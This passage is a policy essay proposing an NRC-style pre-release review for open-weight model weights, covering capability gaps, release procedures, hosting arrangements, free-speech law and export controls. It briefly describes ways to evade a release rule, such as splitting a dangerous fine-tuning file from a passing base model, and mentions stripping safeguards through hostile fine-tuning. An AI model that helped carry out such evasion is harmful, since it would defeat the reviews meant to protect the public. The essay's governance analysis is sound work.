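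Hedlin (2026) argues more broadly, in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, that if the United States stopped publishing open-weight models, Chinese ones would spread anyway and American developers would lose the chance to offer safer alternatives.

Like R Street's argument, this one does not cover the first open-weight model to reach a dangerous ability, and people sometimes use it too early. In June, while the US government was restricting access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Uren (2026) wrote that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over Mythos "moot". But AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking that month, only matched closed models older than Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had brought one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen.

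A moving baseline also leaves nobody responsible for the total risk. One company can cite its competitor's release to justify a slightly better model, which the competitor can then cite to justify its own next release. Because copies of published models survive, the baseline never falls. A fixed baseline would at least show how far the total had risen, even if it were a poor reason to refuse a particular release. Tse and colleagues make a similar recommendation, that developers periodically review whether cumulative trends have changed the appropriate threshold for release.

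### How fast the baseline rises

Researchers usually measure in months how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Barry made such an estimate for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The table compares it with AISI's estimate from July and Raschka's from December.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Ability | Time behind the best closed models |
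|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days |

These figures do not show a steady trend. AISI found that the gap in hacking had been between 6 and 10 months for models released in most of 2025 and had since narrowed. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 months on public ones, whose questions developers can see.

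The gap also changes between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind because the model had not changed. Raschka compared only publicly available models, so the gap with companies' unreleased models may be larger.

A steady gap does not mean a steady baseline. If open-weight models stay six months behind, they improve as fast as the closed ones. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research that measured hacking ability by the length of the tasks models could complete, in terms of the time a person would need. Since 2024 this had doubled every 5.7 months, with open models about 5.7 months behind. At that rate, with a constant gap, the open-weight baseline would rise more than fourfold in a year:

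2^(12 ÷ 5.7) ≈ 4.3

A developer who promised to publish nothing better than existing open-weight models could therefore publish a model a year later that handled tasks four times as long. The harm would not necessarily be four times as great, because attackers also need targets and defenders improve. But because the baseline moves, the promise restricts little over time.

Holding back a closed model may likewise delay the spread of its capabilities by only a few months. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that an open-weight model with similarly strong hacking abilities arrived about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In the meantime, selected defenders to whom Anthropic had given Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

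It is less clear whether the rising baseline has caused a matching rise in harm. A few weeks before writing *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) had argued that GLM-5.3 had changed little in the month or more since its release, and that publishing Mythos itself would have sped up existing risks rather than created a new kind of disaster. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert largely stood by this but admitted to being "nervous about it". The disclosures show that people are finding more flaws, but not how many attacks succeeded because someone had downloaded a particular model.

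### Splitting a model

A ban on splitting would be harder to write for models than for waste, because a base model can become much better at hacking without any change to its initial training, as happened with GLM-5.3. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai announced in August that it used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", which is the further training that developers give a model after its initial training. There is no sign that Z.ai was trying to evade a rule.

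A developer who wanted to evade a rule could publish the base model with passing test results, then release the dangerous fine-tuning as a small separate file of changes to the weights. Anyone could combine the two, but neither would look alarming alone, because the base model would lack the dangerous ability and the file would do nothing without the base model.

A developer could also split a release by publishing one model that finds software flaws and another that turns them into working attacks, or by publishing a model first and the tools that let it act on its own later. Averaging test scores is the counterpart of diluting radioactive material. A model that scores 90 percent on one dangerous test and 10 percent on nine others averages 18 percent, so a limit on the average would miss the high score.

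Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a developer makes a material change to the training data, post-training methods, design, tools or form of release. This would catch the separate fine-tuning file if the developer tested it together with the base model. It would not catch a series of small improvements if each test compared the model only with the previous version. To catch those, the definition of a "practice" would have to be broad enough to cover everything a developer built on the same base model, along with the tools meant to go with it, and the tests would have to measure the combined change since the start of the series.

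The definition of splitting should not depend on intent, because companies improve their models in small steps for ordinary commercial reasons, and an outsider could rarely distinguish this from deliberate splitting. The NRC could ban splitting because one licensee held all the waste and had to ask before moving any of it. With models, a stranger can publish the second part, and the developer of the first cannot stop it. The developer can only anticipate this by testing the base model with the fine-tuning and tools that others are likely to add.

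## What would a release procedure for model weights on this pattern look like?

Under a release procedure like the NRC's, a developer would have to apply before publishing a model's weights and show that the model adds almost nothing to what attackers can already download. An independent reviewer would check the evidence, publish a draft evaluation for comment, and approve or refuse the release. Most small models could qualify on test results alone. A model near the frontier would not meet the standard, and a decision to publish it anyway would depend mostly on judgement.

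No country has such a procedure, but the NRC's landfill approvals and three recent proposals for open-weight models supply most of its parts.

### From application to approval

The applicant would describe the model much as a licensee describes its waste. The description would cover the model's size, training data, accompanying tools, the equipment needed to run it and its scores on tests of dangerous abilities. The applicant would also specify whether the weights would go to everyone or to a few institutions.

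The NRC calculates doses for a truck driver, a landfill worker and a later resident. In their place, the reviewer would name particular attackers. Zhang's method describes an attacker by six attributes, each with four or five levels, and works through two examples:

- a radicalized microbiologist with graduate training, who works alone in a shared university laboratory, has less than $1,000 to spend and has been planning for months;
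- a criminal group of five people with rented servers, between $50,000 and $1 million, and about a week to act.

These attackers call for different tests. The microbiologist already knows the subject, so Zhang suggests using volunteers with doctorates or similar training to test whether the model helps with planning. The criminals can use AI tools but know little about their target, so a test for them would measure how much the model speeds up their research over several sessions.

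Another scenario could cover someone with no technical skill who downloads a copy after others have removed its safeguards. The list would never be complete, because attackers choose their own methods, whereas a truck driver follows a known route. The reviewer would have to revise the list as new kinds of misuse appeared.

A reviewer has to be able to check the threshold. Nobody can convert a test score into expected deaths, so the most workable threshold is a comparison with existing models. After hostile fine-tuning, the model must do no better in any scenario than an open-weight model that people can already download and run on similar equipment. The reviewer could fine-tune the existing models in the same way once and publish their scores, so that each applicant doesn't have to repeat the work. The threshold would also need a safety margin for later improvements and a limit on the total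 rise in ability since a fixed date.

A developer whose model fails this test could ask for a fuller review, as the NRC's 1990 policy allowed. But the reviewer would then have to weigh the model's benefits, which the NRC declined to do for waste.

The reviewer would repeat the most important tests, as NRC staff repeated PG&E's dose calculations. This requires full access to the weights. Tse and colleagues explain that ordinary tests, in which evaluators send a model questions and read its answers, show only the minimum it could do in an attacker's hands. Retraining the model gives a better idea of the maximum. The published evaluation would leave out details that might help an attacker.

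Public comment would come before the weights were released, whereas OpenAI published the gpt-oss evaluation and weights together. The NRC consults the states involved, and the reviewer of a model should at least hear from people who would deal with the consequences of misuse, such as software companies and public health agencies.

The NRC required Entergy to sample the water before each shipment. The matching condition for a model, that the developer publish exactly the file the reviewer tested, is much easier to meet. Anyone could check this by comparing the two files' hashes, which are short codes that change if even one number in a file changes. Other conditions could require the developer to warn software companies about flaws the model had found, or to hold back tools that let the model act on its own. Conditions on the people who download the model would achieve less. Tse and colleagues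 note that restrictions on use are often lost when someone modifies a model and uploads it again.

An approval would cover only the tested file, as Entergy's covered only the water it had described. The developer would have to apply again after a material change, and the reviewer would compare the new version with the first approved version.

Changes that other people make to a model are harder to cover. According to Tse and colleagues, the EU's code of practice treats someone who modifies a model as its provider once the changes significantly alter its generality, abilities or systemic risk. A company could follow such a rule, but someone who posts a modified hacking model anonymously probably would not.

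### What the published proposals leave undecided

The three proposals overlap with this procedure, but none has a threshold as definite as "a few millirem".

| Proposal | What it would require | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond the Binary* | Evidence that release is safe, judged by standards from government AI safety institutes; restricted downloads for some powerful models | The thresholds, and who could refuse a release |
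| Zhang's threat-actor method | A description of each attacker in the developer's safety policy and of how each test reflects it; outside audits; a public registry | How much risk is acceptable, and whether to release in stages |
| Tse and colleagues' framework | Tests after hostile modification; comparison with existing models; a rating of green, yellow or red | A number for the threshold, and who is responsible if someone modifies the model for harm |

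*Beyond the Binary* discusses institutions the most. It proposes that AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AISI, develop the thresholds and test methods with experts in fields such as chemical weapons. Developers could then present a safety case, a structured argument that links specific claims about a model to evidence. The paper acknowledges that some future models may be too dangerous to release openly in any form.

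Zhang's proposal would do the most to make the tests trustworthy. An outside body would check that a developer had fully described the attackers it considered, and later that its tests matched those descriptions. The registry would record the descriptions before anyone knew the results, so a developer could not run its tests and then choose an attacker whom the model happened not to help. But the method does not limit the risk, so a developer could comply in full and still publish a very dangerous model.

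Tse and colleagues come closest to a complete procedure. A model in the green zone can be released to everyone if the risk stays broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning. A model in the yellow zone gets a restricted or staged release, and the developer suspends the release of a model in the red zone. The boundary depends partly on how well society could withstand the harm, so a model that is too dangerous to release this year could be acceptable next year if hospitals update their software.

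That is reasonable, but it makes the boundary hard for an outsider to check, because two reviewers can agree on every test score and still disagree about how well hospitals would cope. The framework also names no authority that could overrule a developer's choice of zone, and one of its two sponsors, Z.ai, publishes open-weight models.

### What would correspond to the landfill?

The NRC tolerates a dose of a few millirem from landfill waste partly because the waste stays in a known place, where another regulator supervises the operator. Several arrangements could similarly keep model weights in a known place under supervision.

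| Arrangement | Who has the weights | What remains under control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted institutions | Each approved institution | Who gets a copy, how they protect it, and who gets later versions | A single leak makes the model public |
| Approved hosts | A few companies | Who uses the model, what they ask it and how they fine-tune it; hosts can shut it down | Users must send their data to a host |
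| Research sandbox | The developer or a research centre | Every experiment; the operator can shut it down | Some research needs the raw weights |
| Encrypted weights | Anyone, but only some have a key | Who gets a key | Nobody has demonstrated it on a frontier model |

*Beyond the Binary* recommends letting vetted researchers download models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value. It cites dbGaP and UK Biobank, which give approved researchers access to genetic and health data on condition that they protect it. It also suggests sandboxes, isolated environments where researchers can experiment with a model without handling the weights. Unlike publishing a file, vetted downloads and sandboxes both need continuing money and staff.

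Vetted downloads become riskier as the number of copies grows. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each holder has a 1 percent chance of leaking the weights in a year, and that the leaks are independent:

chance of a leak with 5 holders = 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%

chance of a leak with 50 holders = 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

The NRC can approve one landfill after another with little concern about the number of sites, because a leak from one might expose only the people nearby, and only to some of the waste. One leaked copy of a model could reach everyone, so a reviewer would have to limit how many parties hold the weights.

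Approved hosts are the closest equivalent to a landfill. A few companies would hold the weights, check their customers' identities and watch for abuse. With several companies offering the model instead of only its developer, hosts would compete on price, and customers could still use the model if one host withdrew it. A hospital that cannot send its records to any host could apply to hold the weights itself.

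The match is imperfect because a landfill operator earns money by burying waste and has no reason to dig it up, whereas a company that hosts a model earns money when people use it and so has a reason to be lenient about who they are. The state of Idaho also regulated the landfill before the nuclear waste arrived. No agency oversees model hosts in that way, so someone would have to inspect the hosts as well as the model.

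### Two models in the procedure

Suppose a university has trained a small model that writes medical notes in Swahili and runs on an ordinary laptop. A company has built a large model that is nearly as good as the best closed models at hacking and biology. Both developers ask for unrestricted release. The scores in the table are invented, and all represent results from tests after hostile fine-tuning. The small model's rivals are open-weight models that also run on a laptop.

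| Question | Medical-notes model | Near-frontier model | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks solved, against the best rival | 12% against 30% | 60% against 20% | Evidence |
| Laboratory problems solved, against the best rival | 31% against 45% | 58% against 50%, with a margin of error of 10 points | Evidence, but inconclusive for the large model |
| Do the tests cover what attackers need? | Probably | Uncertain | Judgement |
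| How much harm would any extra ability cause? | No extra ability found | Unknown | Judgement |
| Decision | Unrestricted release | Approved hosts only | |

The university's model passes because it is clearly weaker than a model any attacker can already use on the same laptop. The reviewer still has to use some judgement, because medical training data might have given the model an ability that the standard tests miss. The reviewer could ask for one more biology test and still approve the release within weeks.

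The company's model clearly fails on hacking. Its biology result is harder to interpret because the 8-point lead is within the margin of error. If the applicant has to prove its case, an unclear result counts against it. The company could pay for a larger test, but a more precise score would not show whether the model's lead includes the one step the microbiologist was missing.

The reviewer then has to answer questions that the tests cannot settle. One is whether six months with approved hosts would give software companies enough time to fix the flaws the model can find. The reviewer would also have to weigh the loss to security teams that want their own copies and can't have them against attacks that might never happen.

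If a foreign company published an equally capable model during those six months, the American company could apply again and pass the hacking comparison with the same file. A limit on the total rise since a fixed date might still count against the model. But refusing release would then protect few people, so the limit would be more useful as a warning to the government than as a reason to withhold this model.

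### Cost, foreign competition and capture

A slow or expensive review would hurt small developers most. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the public site Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025. Spending one working day reviewing each would take about 900 people a full year. Testing would also be expensive. Zhang puts the cost of one test, large-scale malicious fine-tuning of an open-weight model, at $1 million to $10 million, which is more than most universities could spend on a single release.

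The procedure would therefore need a general exemption for weak models. A developer could publish a model without applying if it scored far below a listed open-weight model on cheap, standard tests, unless the developer had trained it specifically for hacking or biology. Individual review would cover only the strongest models, perhaps a few dozen a year. The exemption would be a general release rule of the kind the NRC never adopted for waste, and developers would probably publish some dangerous specialized models under it without review.

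An American scheme would not cover foreign releases. An August 2026 article in Just Security raised the same objection as Hedlin, that stopping American releases would leave the rest of the world relying on Chinese models. The objection is strong against a ban but weaker against a comparative threshold, because an American developer could always publish a model as capable as the best foreign one already available. Publishing a more capable one would require a fuller review, so the United States would give up the lead in open-weight models but remain competitive.

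Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how soon someone else would publish a similar model. If that would take a few months, defenders gain that much time. They could gain more if China restricted its own developers, but an American reviewer could not rely on that.

A reviewer might also come to serve the companies it reviews. Companies that sell closed models would benefit if slow reviews held back free competitors. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, observed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were at first missing from the industry letter defending open weights. OpenAI and Google signed within days. Their absence does not prove a motive. Those three companies also employ many of the people who know how to test frontier models, and a new agency would want to hire some of them.

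Capture could also work in the other direction, if officials who wanted American models to spread abroad approved them too easily. Publishing the threshold, the evaluation and the reasons for each decision would help against both kinds of capture, as would a firm deadline and a right of appeal for outsiders as well as the applicant. The current American review framework is still secret and offers the public none of these protections.

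### Who has to prove what?

The NRC and *Beyond the Binary* both put the burden of proof on whoever wants the release. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press similarly argued that developers should have to reduce their models' risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish the weights.

*Responsibility follows control*, an essay from July 2026, argues that governments should rarely block a release and should instead regulate whoever controls each decision. For example, carmakers certify that their cars meet safety standards, drivers must pass a test, and a bar can lose its licence. For AI, this would mean duties for developers, hosts and businesses that use models. This is a good approach for most harms. But unlike a driver's licence, a model that someone has downloaded to a private computer cannot be taken away. For severe misuse by people who keep models this way, publication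 may be the last decision that anyone can regulate.

The fairest procedure would divide the burden of proof between the developer and the reviewer. The developer knows the model best, so it should have to show how capable the model is and how it compares with existing ones. If the model is more capable, the reviewer should have to say which attacker it would help and why the difference matters. The developer could then answer that specific objection, for example by removing hazardous biology from the training data. Without this requirement, a reviewer could refuse any strong model because no test can prove it safe.

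### Licensing and free speech

Congress would probably have to create the procedure. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examined approval rules for AI models, using the NRC's reactor licences as one template. They concluded that existing law gives no agency enough authority, because courts expect Congress to explicitly authorize agency decisions of great economic and political importance. They also warned that agencies usually write rules too slowly for AI. Congress could reduce this problem by setting the procedure in law but letting the reviewer update the list of comparison models without a new rule each time.

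Developers might then challenge the law under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", such as requiring permission before someone speaks. The challenge would therefore depend largely on whether publishing weights counts as speech.

The main precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, needed the State Department's permission to publish an encryption program. He sued, and a federal appeals court held that his source code was protected speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled, so the opinion has no legal force. Other courts have nonetheless adopted its reasoning. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment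 covered a program for unlocking DVDs, but upheld an order against distributing it.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights differ from source code because people do not use them to communicate. An engineer can read a short program and understand its idea, but nobody can understand a model by reading its billions of numbers, which mainly serve as instructions to a machine.

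Others would protect AI more broadly. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, relies on the public's right to receive information and on a company's right to make editorial choices, such as which training data to use. An article in Lawfare describes language models as a form of "pure speech", which would require the government to meet the strictest constitutional test. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position, arguing that weights and outputs may have some protection but many safety laws could survive.

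Rozenshtein's distinction is persuasive for the weights file itself, but it may not settle every case. A limit on biological ability partly concerns what a model can explain to a person, so it looks more like control over information than a limit on hacking ability does, which concerns what a model can do to a computer. Rozenshtein also accepts that a restriction on weights could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all. A law that let approved hosts offer the model would be easier to defend, because people could still use it.

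Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) concludes that the law is unclear, but that any licensing system should still include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court set out the classic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. It required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove there that the film was unprotected. Later decisions relaxed some of these requirements for other kinds of licence.

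A procedure with short deadlines and prompt court review would satisfy much of this. The burden of proof is harder to reconcile, because *Freedman* puts it on the government and the NRC puts it on the applicant. If courts treated weights like films, a reviewer might have to either prove a specific danger in court or approve the company's near-frontier model, in which case the unclear biology result would favour publication.

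### What export controls can still reach

Export controls are a poor substitute for review before release because they have little effect on weights that are already public. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a January 2025 rule that controlled the export of some closed models' weights but excluded public weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule later that year. Controls could in principle apply before publication, as they did to Bernstein's program. An article in Just Security objected that such controls would end open access by forcing developers to identify everyone who downloads a model, and would do little about misuse inside the United States.

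Once the weights are public, the government can still control some of what people need to run them. Khawam argues that export controls can work if they target the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are the most obvious one. At one byte per parameter, the weights of Kimi K3 would fill 2,800 gigabytes:

2,800 GB ÷ 80 GB per chip = 35 chips

Zhang gives a price of about $40,000 for a chip of this size, so buying 35 would cost about $1.4 million. Most attackers would rent them from a data centre instead, and the data centre could refuse.

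A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 applies this idea to some foreign customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule could make it harder for such a company to run or retrain a large open-weight model, but it would not stop an American criminal from renting the same chips or anyone from running a small model on a laptop.
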